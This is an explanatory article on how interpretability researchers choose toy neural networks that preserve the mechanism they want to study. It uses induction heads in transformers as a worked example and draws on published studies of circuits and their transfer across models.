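# Choosing toy models that preserve the mechanism you want to study

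## What a toy model is and what it leaves out

In neural network research, a toy model is a simplified network, dataset or both, built to study one behaviour of a larger system. The larger system is usually a full-scale language model, a network trained on broad text to predict what comes next. Toy models are common in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe the computations inside a network in terms a person can follow. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compare this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, and note that many of the field's studies used only toy or small models. If the findings carry over to large models, researchers save a great deal of work, because otherwise they would have to analyse each large model separately.

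### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and so are most of the toy models of them. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the text it looks up a vector (a list of numbers), and this vector is the starting value of a running total that the network keeps for that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. The layers of the network then work on it in order. Each layer reads the vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back in, so that after layer $l$ the vector $h$ at a given position is

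$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

where $a^{l}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $f^{l}$ the output of its MLP. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. That is its prediction of the next token.

An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It has two separable functions, selecting which positions to copy from and selecting what to copy. Each layer has several heads side by side, and GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model still widely used in interpretability research, has 144 across all its layers. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at one position without access to the others, using two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them. Without attention, a transformer could predict the next token only from the current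 one. It might learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but little beyond such patterns.

The numbers in the matrices are the network's weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers the network computes from a particular input, so they change from one input to the next.

Training starts from random weights. The network makes predictions on a batch of examples, and a formula turns the errors into a single number, the loss. For a language model, the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. An optimiser, the rule for updating weights, then changes every weight slightly in a direction that should lower the loss, which completes one training step. A random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, so repeating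 the same experiment with a different seed can give a different result.

Interpretability researchers look for features and circuits inside neural networks. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually pictured as a direction in its activation space. For example, the word "dog" might move the activation vector along one direction for "animal" and another for "pet". A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out a computation.

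### Why researchers shrink the problem

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, 96 layers and a residual stream 12,288 numbers wide. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) used a transformer with two layers, a width of 128 and about 400,000 parameters, not counting token embeddings. Kimi K3 has about seven million times as many parameters.

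Large networks are hard to study mainly because they are complex, not because they are opaque, at least for whoever holds the weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make this point in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, noting that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and loss value during training. With a small network, the experimenter can also check everything.

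He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, asked which sets of attention heads in GPT-2 small are enough to carry the answer in one simple grammatical task. The model's 144 heads form $2^{144}$ possible sets, a 44-digit number and too many to test. So across the whole model they tested only single heads and pairs, and they tested every possible set only for the 14 most influential heads, which form 16,384 sets. In some small recurrent networks (which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward), they could test every set of internal units.

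Another advantage of synthetic data is that the right answer is known. One task in Power and colleagues' work was division modulo 97, arithmetic that wraps round after 96 much as a clock wraps round after twelve. The network received each number as a symbol with no hint of its size, and it trained on half of all the possible equations. The experimenters knew the rule behind the data and exactly which equations the network had never met, so high accuracy on those could not come from memory. With text from the web, it is very hard to be sure what rule produced the data or which examples are new to the network.

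Small networks also take little compute to retrain, so researchers can average results over many random seeds, which is impractical with a trillion-parameter model. Power and colleagues ran their experiments quickly on a single graphics processor, repeating most of them over three seeds and some over seven. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) used ten networks per task that differed only in seed. Repeated runs matter because chance variation can be as large as the effect under study. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) found that with ordinary pretraining of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, random starting weights or data order alone can change benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4%, while the improvement a researcher hopes to detect may be 2%.

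A toy model leaves out parts of the full model, and some omissions matter much more than others. Elhage and colleagues' toy transformers of 2021 have at most two layers, no MLPs, no biases (constants that a layer adds to its output) and no layer normalisation (a rescaling step between layers). Dropping the biases loses nothing in principle, because a network without them can exactly reproduce one that has them, given one extra dimension that always equals one. Layer normalisation mostly folds into the neighbouring weights. But nothing in an attention-only network replaces the MLPs, and the paper describes the absence of MLPs as a major weakness.

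### Network, data and training settings

"Toy model" can mean a small network, a made-up dataset or both, and people often misunderstand each other when they use the term. Ziming Liu (2026), in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, traces the confusion to physics, where the term comes from. In physics, a toy model simplifies only the explanation, and the data come from nature. In AI, the experimenter also controls the data. Liu therefore writes "Model = Network + Data" and treats each part as either simple or complex, which gives four regimes.

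Much of machine-learning theory studies simple networks trained on simple data. Liu's example is *The emergence of sparse attention* by Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), who wanted equations for the moment when a network learns to attend to the few tokens that matter. Each input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors with $d$ numbers each, and the right answer depends only on the last vector. The network is a single attention layer, simplified to learn one score per position that stays the same whatever the tokens contain.

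Allen-Zhu's work pairs simple data with complex networks. The networks use realistic architectures (transformers and their main competitors), and the data come from five synthetic tasks that each isolate one skill. In one task, the network sees a shuffled list of links of the form "A leads to B" and has to name the item several links further on without writing down the steps between. The 1.3-billion-parameter models that Allen-Zhu trained on ordinary text failed at even two steps of reasoning, whereas much smaller networks learned longer chains from the synthetic data. Researchers can therefore compare architectures on this skill in the toy setting, but such a comparison would be close to meaningless outside it.

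Liu describes using a simple network on complex data as the traditional way of doing science, with the network serving as a hypothesis about the data. If a network with a certain symmetry built in fits a dataset well, the data probably have that symmetry. The small attention-only transformers of Elhage and colleagues also fall into this regime because they model real text. The remaining regime, complex data with a complex network, is mainstream AI, including GPT-3. Liu counts everything except this last regime as a toy model, and stresses that simplicity is a matter of degree.

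Liu's scheme has no separate category for how the network learns. Simon and colleagues list four ingredients of a deep learning system: the architecture, the data, the task (the loss that training is meant to reduce) and the learning rule, which includes the starting weights and settings such as step size. The learning rule can be idealised too. Zucchet and colleagues did this by assuming that training takes infinitely small steps. Under that assumption, the loss sits on a plateau before it suddenly drops, and the length of the plateau grows roughly as $T\sqrt{d}$. Simulations of the stripped-down layer matched these predictions almost perfectly.

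They then trained a standard transformer with two layers and four heads on a slightly more realistic version of the task, using Adam, the usual optimiser for such networks. The plateau and sudden drop remained, and longer sequences and larger vectors still delayed the drop, but the plateau now grew as $T^{0.80}d^{1.29}$. Doubling $d$ lengthened the wait about 2.4 times, where the idealised theory predicts 1.4. In follow-up tests, they traced the change to a combination of the optimiser, the architecture and the details of the task. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent slowed learning substantially. The toy model correctly predicted the direction of the effects but not their size, partly because of the training rule.

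### In-context learning, grokking and superposition

Researchers have built toy models of many things, but three have drawn an unusual amount of this work.

In-context learning means doing better at a task because of examples or other text in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Brown and colleagues used the term for a model that picks up a task from an instruction or a few demonstrations, and left open whether it learns something new or recognises a pattern from training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) uses a looser measure, which is how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) extends the term to any case where context appreciably lowers the loss on what follows.

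Grokking is a sharp rise in a network's accuracy on unseen data long after it has fitted its training data. In Power and colleagues' division task, accuracy on the training equations was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the unseen equations took close to a million steps to reach the same level.

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated it in small networks with synthetic data in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), but added that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Superposition is a property of a network's internal representations, whereas in-context learning is visible from outputs alone and grokking from accuracy curves alone.

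### One accuracy curve, two mechanisms

Liu quotes a common complaint about toy models: even when a result does carry over to the real model, it may hold "for entirely different reasons". One of Liu's own student projects got stuck at this point. An image-generating network had shown an odd phenomenon on a standard set of photographs, and the student reproduced it with a tiny network and two-dimensional data, but could not tell whether the cause was the same. (Liu's advice is to cross the gap between toy and real model one change at a time.)

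Suppose a researcher wants to know how a language model finds a phone number in a list of names and numbers. She trains small networks on sequences such as K 4 R 7 B 2 R, where the right continuation is 7, the digit that followed the earlier R. By an oversight, the final letter in her sequences always matches the second pair. One network learns to search for the earlier copy of the letter and output what came after it. Another learns to output the fourth symbol. Both get every test sequence right, and their accuracy might even climb at the same training step. The two networks have the same behaviour (what a model does as seen from its inputs, outputs and loss curves) but different mechanisms (the internal computations that produce the behaviour). If the language model searches by letter, only the first network is a faithful reduction of it, a simplification in which the behaviour still comes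 from the mechanism found in the full-scale model.

Better test data would distinguish the two networks here, because the second one fails on the third pair. Similarly, *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports two ways that transformers learn to sort lists, which can be distinguished by testing on lists longer than those in training.

New inputs do not always help, though. He and colleagues built two networks, one with feedback loops and one a plain one-way chain, that give the same outputs with exactly the same probabilities at the moment of response. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that moment cannot distinguish the two, however many are run. Recording one interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

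Variety also arises without a special construction. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether the number of ones in a sequence so far is odd or even, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. The team then replaced the activations of chosen units with those from a different sequence and checked whether the output changed to match. The smallest set that reliably carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Language models with the GPT-2 small architecture, trained the same way from different seeds, also varied, needing either two or three attention heads for the grammatical task when the team set a strict threshold.

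Counts like these may exaggerate the differences. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examined three one-layer transformers, trained from different seeds on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Their weights differed, but each network relied on a three-dimensional subspace of its activations that was necessary and sufficient for the task, and the three subspaces held the same information in different coordinates. Similarly, in the work on decompiling transformers, the seed affected whether a network could handle longer inputs, but the networks that yielded a readable program tended to yield similar ones. So a circuit of three units may well run the same algorithm as a circuit of two, distributed differently across the units, and whether that counts as one mechanism or two depends on how finely one distinguishes mechanisms. The two lookup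 networks differ by any sensible standard, because a researcher who used the second as a model of the first would predict the wrong answer when the question was about another pair.

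## Deciding what the toy model must preserve

The researcher's first step, before any training, is to write down what would count as the same mechanism. Any two transformers resemble each other in some ways, so someone who looks for resemblances only after training will nearly always find a few, and may persuade herself that they are the ones that matter.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which circuits in two models could correspond. The idea comes from neurophysiology, where researchers compare nerve cells by what they do, when they fire and how they connect. Take attention heads that attend to the previous token. A claim that two models share such heads could mean any of the following:

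- Functional: both models contain heads that do this job, wherever those heads are.
- Developmental: the heads appear at the same point in training, say after 2 billion tokens.
- Positional: the heads sit at the same depth, either in absolute terms (layer 3) or in relative terms (halfway up).
- Relational: the heads connect to other parts in the same way, for example by feeding induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it.
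- Configurational: the heads' weights occupy the same region of weight space.

Trott thinks the functional axis is probably the only strictly necessary one. Agreement on the other axes adds confidence, and disagreement can be informative if it corresponds to a known difference between the models.

A toy model can't meet all five requirements. A two-layer network has no counterpart to layer 40 of 96. Two billion tokens of a single synthetic task are not comparable to two billion tokens of web text, and a weight matrix 128 numbers wide is not in the same space as one 12,288 wide. A toy model can still preserve what the parts do, how they connect, and perhaps the order in which they form.

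### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on previous-token heads in Pythia, a family of open language models released with checkpoints (copies saved during training). The test covered four sizes, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and nine random seeds of each. For every head $h$ and every sentence of $n$ tokens, Trott computed

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{A_h(2,1) + A_h(3,2) + \dots + A_h(n,n-1)}{n-1}$$

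where $A_h(i,j)$ is the share of its attention that the head directs from token $i$ to token $j$. The sum starts at the second token because the first has no predecessor. A head that always looked exactly one token back would score 1. The sentences came from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each, and Trott scored each model at 16 checkpoints, most of them from the first 1,000 training steps.

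Strong previous-token attention appeared at about the same time in all four sizes, around step 1,000 of 143,000, or roughly 2 billion tokens. One smooth curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95% of the variation and put the onset between steps 512 and 2,000. The models' curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of one size and at 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, so the narrow onset window is better evidence that the timing agreed. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher.

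The heads' positions were much less consistent than their timing. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 or layer 4 depending on the seed, and across model sizes they tended only loosely towards the middle layers. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that heads that help the 14-million-parameter model interpret ambiguous words also formed at similar times across seeds but in different layers.

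Relative depth is a better guide to matching heads between models if the architecture stays fixed. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, retrained small GPT-like models up to 50 times each and used attention patterns to match each head to its closest counterpart in the other runs. Most heads' best matches were at a similar depth. The middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. Training with weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, made heads considerably more repeatable, so agreement between runs depends partly on the optimiser even when the architecture is fixed.

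Trott measured where the heads attend but didn't test what they contribute to the model's predictions. A head's attention pattern can be a poor guide to its contribution. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, studied the indirect-object task, in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with "Ann". Xu picked out the heads with strong previous-token attention in two language models of about a billion parameters and replaced their outputs with averages. Accuracy fell by 82 percentage points in Pythia 1B and rose by 6 in OLMo 1B. Doing the same to the heads in Pythia 1B that attended to the right name, as if to copy it, raised accuracy by 7 points. Xu's exact figures call for some caution, because the paper also reports 13% accuracy for GPT-2 small on this task, where other researchers have measured about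 99%.

### One algorithm, changing heads

The case for ignoring which particular heads a circuit uses goes back to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024). Most circuit research at the time examined a single model at the end of training, but Tigges and colleagues followed circuits for four simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training, in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

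Individual heads gained and lost roles during training, while performance stayed steady. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying the correct name in the indirect-object task after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which continued sequences such as days of the week, lost that role late in training just as a head six layers higher gained it.

The algorithm for identifying indirect objects also stayed stable during training. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others use this to steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one. Tigges and colleagues intervened on the connections between these groups at many checkpoints, and each connection generally carried more than half of its maximum possible effect. The same steps appeared in larger models, although the circuits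 had more parts and the 160-million-parameter version lacked one type of head found in the others. This is encouraging for using small models to study large ones, but the tasks were easy enough for small models to do, and all the models came from one family with the same training data.

Agreement between models is weaker across families than within them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) introduces a way to test whether two models run the same algorithm without first describing it. Sun and Toneva alter parts of one model outside its circuit to create variants that should still run the same algorithm, then check whether the other model's activations can be told apart from those of the variants. On indirect objects, the average score (1 means indistinguishable) was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and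 0.13 between the two. Pythia-160M matched Pythia-2.8B, so a researcher could study the smaller model in place of the larger one.

Sun and Toneva also calibrated the score on hand-built transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Different sorting procedures scored 0.43 against each other on average, and sorting scored 0.01 against counting. So a researcher has to choose how close a match she needs. If she only cares whether a network sorts or counts, she can treat two sorting procedures as the same mechanism.

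### Variants of one task

A target such as "how the model does indirect objects" assumes that there is one way in which it does them. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this assumption in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the number of names, for instance, or the word order, while keeping the rule for the right answer. For each variant they found a circuit $C$, and measured how much of the full model $G$'s performance it retained:

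$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the model's margin in favour of the correct answer over a wrong one. In $m(C)$, everything outside the circuit receives activations from an altered prompt, and in $m(\varnothing)$ the circuit does too. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the altered run.

They then tried each circuit on the other variants. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred both ways, 86 transferred only one way, and 7 did not transfer in either direction. One variant lists eight objects in eight boxes and asks what is in a given box. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

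The 7 pairs are the strongest evidence of separate mechanisms. The 86 one-way pairs are ambiguous, because one circuit may contain the other plus some extra parts. All nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence transferred both ways, compared with 3 of 21 for indirect objects. On this evidence, sequence copying is a much safer target for a toy model, and someone modelling retrieval from a list should specify the list's length and which item the question is about.

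Transfer tests matter because circuits can look different and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with one group of words also worked for the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the team trained small transformers to have two separate mechanisms, and the same tests detected both. Overlap between circuits was also a poor guide to transfer in Rai and colleagues' data, where the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction.

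High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit implements a single mechanism either. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes, they found one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes in Llama. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes.

### What differently trained networks share

If heads, layers and connections all vary, a researcher might look for something that doesn't. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* describes a method for this. At a chosen layer, the method collects the activations for many inputs in a matrix $H$ (centred on their mean), and in a matrix $J$ it collects how strongly the relevant outputs respond to a small change in each activation. A singular value decomposition, which ranks patterns by strength, is then applied to their product:

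$$HJ^{\top} = U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad \text{core} = \mathrm{span}(H^{\top}U_r)$$

$U_r$ holds the $r$ strongest directions, where a direction is strong if the activations vary along it and the output is sensitive to it. To test the core that these directions span, keep only the core, which should preserve performance, and then remove only the core, which should destroy performance. The last step is to fit a linear map to the activity inside the core to find out what it computes.

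The one-layer networks with three-dimensional cores had learned sequences of four symbols, in which each symbol repeats with probability 0.75 and is otherwise followed by the next one. Keeping only the core gave 74.8% accuracy, the same as the whole network and almost the best possible, while removing it reduced accuracy to chance, at 24 to 26%. The cores of different networks were at angles of 76 to 89 degrees to each other, so comparing their directions directly would have shown almost nothing in common. But the linear maps had nearly the same eigenvalues, which don't depend on the choice of coordinates, and these matched the eigenvalues of the rule that generated the data.

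The size of a core is less stable. In networks trained on modular addition, cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions when training with weight decay continued long after the networks had learned the task. A toy model's core therefore shouldn't need the same number of dimensions as the full-scale model's.

The method also works on full-scale models. In six of them, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a single direction controls whether a verb is singular or plural. Reversing the activations along this direction after "The key next to the cabinets" cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Predicting indirect objects required cores at two places, the repeated name and the end of the sentence, with 16 to 143 dimensions in total. When a linear map from one place to the other was taken from one model and translated into another's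 coordinates, it predicted on average 60% of the second model's response to an intervention, compared with 77% for the second model's own map.

This seems to conflict with Sun and Toneva's low score between GPT-2 and Pythia, but the six models didn't include Pythia, and the two methods measure different things. A core shows what information passes through a layer, but two networks could produce that information by different steps. *What, Where, and How* (2026) makes a similar distinction after comparing two models of computer code. The same concepts had circuits in both models, but the layers that processed them and the way the circuits built up differed (with only two models, it is impossible to say why). A shared core is enough for controlling whether a verb is singular, but not for learning how attention heads find the subject.

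### Turning the target into signatures

A signature is a measurable trace that the proposed mechanism must leave and that rival mechanisms would not. To find one, a researcher describes each part of the mechanism, lists other mechanisms that would give the same answers, and looks for measurements that would differ between them.

In the earlier lookup task, K 4 R 7 B 2 R should continue with 7. Suppose the mechanism we want to study is a two-step search, as in induction heads. An early head copies each letter onto the digit after it, and a later head finds the digit that carries the final letter. Other mechanisms also output 7 here. One finds the earlier R directly and then moves one place to the right, and another always outputs the fourth symbol.

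| Measurement | Two-step search | Find R, move right | Fourth symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the last head looks | At the 7 | At the 7 | At the 7 |
| Answer if the final letter becomes K | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Answer if the letters copied onto the 7 and the 2 trade places inside the network | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Early copying head forms before accuracy rises | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

The attention pattern cannot serve as a signature here, because all three mechanisms produce it. Changing the final letter rules out only the fourth-symbol rule. The internal swap distinguishes the target from both rivals and tests the relation between the two heads, the part of the mechanism the researcher most wants to preserve. The order of formation is supporting evidence. She sets no requirement for layer numbers or regions of weight space.

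She should also set a pass mark and a control in advance. She might require the answer to follow the swap in 90% of new sequences, and to change in fewer than 5% when she makes the same swap in randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Such controls can change the conclusion. When Xu removed the heads that seemed responsible for continuing sequences in OLMo 1B, accuracy fell by 81 points, but removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 58 points on average.

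Finally, the signature has to be measurable in the full-scale model. The swap meets this requirement if the weights are open, because the researcher can give a language model a list of names and numbers, exchange the same internal information, and see whose number the model outputs.

### Four grades for what happened later

Once researchers have looked for a toy mechanism in full-scale language models, the result falls into one of four grades:

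- Confirmed: an intervention in a full-scale model changed the behaviour as the mechanism predicts. In the lookup example, the swap makes the model give the other person's number.
- Partly confirmed: the mechanism is present but explains only part of the behaviour, or only a quantity matches. The swap might work for short lists and fail for long ones, or accuracy might merely rise at the predicted point in training.
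- Contradicted: a test in a full-scale model found otherwise, for example that the model retrieves the number by its place in the list.
- Untested: everything else, including mechanisms that researchers have checked only in other toy models.

Even Pythia-14M counts as full-scale, because it was trained on broad text. But a result in it is weaker evidence about current models than a result in a model with billions of parameters. Attention scores like Trott's can support "partly confirmed" at most, since they involve no intervention.

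The label "contradicted" needs care when the only test was removing a part. In the work on algorithmic cores, removing the indirect-object core at the end of the sentence left the behaviour largely intact in all six models, presumably because other parts of the network could still supply the answer. But reversing the same core made the models give the wrong name almost every time.

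## Choosing the network: induction heads

The smallest network that can contain a mechanism is usually the best place to study it, because the researcher has to account for every extra part. One way to find that network is to start with a minimal one and add a layer at a time until the behaviour appears. Elhage and colleagues did this with attention-only transformers, and induction heads appeared at two layers. Trott considers these heads unusually good candidates for carrying over to other models, partly because copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token is an obvious way to predict the next one.

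### Zero layers, one layer, two layers

A transformer with no layers computes only $W_U W_E$, where $W_E$ converts the current token into a vector and $W_U$ converts that vector into scores for the next token. Like any transformer without attention, it can learn only which tokens tend to follow the current one.

One layer of attention heads adds skip-trigrams, patterns "A … B C" in which an earlier token A changes the probability that C follows B. For instance, after "keep … in", a head can raise the probability of "mind". Each head can be described by two large tables, one for how strongly it attends from B back to A and one for how attending to A changes the probability of each possible C. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. That is too many to read, but a researcher can still look up any particular case.

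Splitting the pattern into two tables causes a particular kind of mistake, because the effect of A on C can't depend on B. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, meaning they raised the probability of whatever token they attended to. This is a crude kind of in-context learning. After a name appears once, it becomes more likely to appear again, but only after tokens that names like it usually follow.

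In a two-layer network, second-layer attention heads can use the output of first-layer heads. Most heads in the two-layer model didn't combine in this way, and only one first-layer head fed substantially into the second layer. That head attended mainly to the previous token, and the heads that used its output were induction heads.

### The induction circuit step by step

Take the sequence A B C A, where the letters stand for any tokens at all. If the earlier pattern repeats, B comes next. To choose where to attend, a head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position it could attend to, and it attends most where query and key match. The circuit then works as follows:

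1. In layer 1, a previous-token head copies the identity of each token one place to the right. At B's position it writes "the previous token was A" into the residual stream, alongside the information that the token there is B.
2. In layer 2, the induction head computes a query from the final A that matches any key containing "the previous token was A". Only B's position has one.
3. The induction head attends to B's position, copies the identity of the token there, and so raises the probability of B.

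| Position | Token | What layer 1 adds | Matches the final A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Nothing, as no token comes before it | No |
| 2 | B | "The previous token was A" | Yes |
| 3 | C | "The previous token was B" | No |
| 4 | A | "The previous token was C" | No |

A standard one-layer transformer can't do this. Let $e_j$ be the vector for the token at position $j$. Leaving position information aside, a first-layer head attends from position $i$ to position $j$ according to the score

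$$s(i,j) = e_i^{\top} W e_j$$

where $W$ is a matrix of learned weights. In the example, the score between the final A and position 2 depends only on the tokens A and B. It would be exactly the same if B had come after C. The head can therefore attend to B because B often follows A in general, but not because B followed A in this text. In an induction head, the first layer has shifted the keys by one place, and the score becomes

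$$s(i,j) = e_i^{\top} W e_{j-1}$$

Now position 2 gets a high score because the token before it is also A. If $W$ gives a high score to any token paired with itself, the rule works for every token in the vocabulary and for pairs that never occurred in training.

Elhage and colleagues checked this with a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary text doesn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. They also found support in the weights, where the matrices for matching and for copying both had mostly positive eigenvalues. This suggests that tokens tend to match themselves and raise their own probability.

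### The smallest network that works

What the circuit really needs is a key that contains the previous token, and a second layer is just the standard way to get one. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by building the shift into the attention heads themselves. They replaced each key $k_j$ with a blend of itself and its predecessor:

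$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own number $\alpha$, which the function $\sigma$ maps to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models never acquire, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. So two layers is the right choice only for a standard transformer. For another architecture, the researcher has to work out which information must reach which position, and how many steps that takes.

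The part of the network that matters can be tiny. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a modified two-layer transformer on a minimal task and proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the weights. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the induction head's emergence. The time it took to emerge grew with the square of the context length, which is a good reason to keep sequences short in a toy model.

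A network that can hold a mechanism won't necessarily learn it. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) trained identical small transformers on two kinds of synthetic data with the same surface statistics. One kind was layered, with a hidden variable for the whole sequence influencing hidden variables for its segments, which influenced the tokens. The other kind had no sequence-level variable. Induction heads were significantly more pronounced in the transformers trained on the layered data. In a larger comparison, a model trained on a layered synthetic grammar developed induction heads much as the language model OLMo-1B does, but a model trained on simple N-gram statistics (which predict each token from the few before it) did not.

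### What the missing parts cost

MLPs hold two thirds of the parameters of a standard transformer, so an attention-only toy model leaves out most of the network. This matters less for induction heads, because their circuit moves information between positions, which only attention can do. But *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in small open language models, switching off the MLP in the same layer as the strongest induction head affected copying about as much as switching off the head, or more. The comparison is slightly unfair, since an MLP is much larger than one head.

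Leaving out layer normalisation tends to make the effect of an intervention, such as removing a head, look clearer than it would in a real model. If two heads in a real model do similar jobs and a researcher removes one, the rescaling before the output can partly hide the loss. Other parts of the network may also compensate, which researchers call the Hydra effect.

Positional encoding, the way a transformera represents word order, is the most important of these choices for induction heads. Without position information, a first-layer head would treat the earlier tokens as an unordered collection and couldn't single out the previous one. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues add position information only to the queries and keys, not to the residual stream. GPT-2 adds it to the residual stream, which makes a second algorithm possible. A head at the final A finds the earlier A and copies its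 position, and a later head adds one to that position and attends there. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this "pointer arithmetic" in GPT-2.

This is the "find R, move right" rival from the phone-number example, so that rival was plausible. A toy model whose residual stream has no position information can't learn it. For a researcher studying GPT-2, such a toy model may copy perfectly and still be the wrong reduction. Many newer models use rotary encoding, which applies position only to queries and keys, so that simpler toy model matches them better.

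### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. Their proposal included "fuzzy" induction heads, which match similar tokens instead of identical ones. They studied 34 models, from one-layer attention-only networks to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, and measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens.

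In every model with more than one layer, this measure rose abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, from less than 0.15 nats (the natural-log unit of loss) to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump.

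The paper has six lines of evidence and rates how well each supports the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning:

| Line of evidence | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
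| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No test |
| Some of the heads also translate or match abstract patterns | – | – | Plausibility |
| The known circuit should help with later tokens | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Measurements look alike from small to large | – | – | Analogy |

The evidence was causal for small attention-only models because the team could remove their heads one at a time, which it did more than 50,000 times across the smaller models. Without MLPs, in-context learning has to be a sum of contributions from attention heads, so these removals (ablations) measure each head's contribution fairly directly. Nearly all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. For the full-scale models, the team had no ablations and only about 15 snapshots of each training run, compared with 200 for the small models. Two things that appear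 together in 15 snapshots could easily have a common cause. The paper suggests that this cause may be the model first learning to combine heads across layers, with induction heads only one of the results.

The measure also can't be tracking the few-shot ability for which GPT-3 became known, because a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model had about the same score after the jump. The large model predicted better throughout the text, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens.

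### Do full-scale models have induction heads?

Olsson and colleagues claimed that full-scale language models have induction heads and that these heads explain most in-context learning. These two claims need separate assessments.

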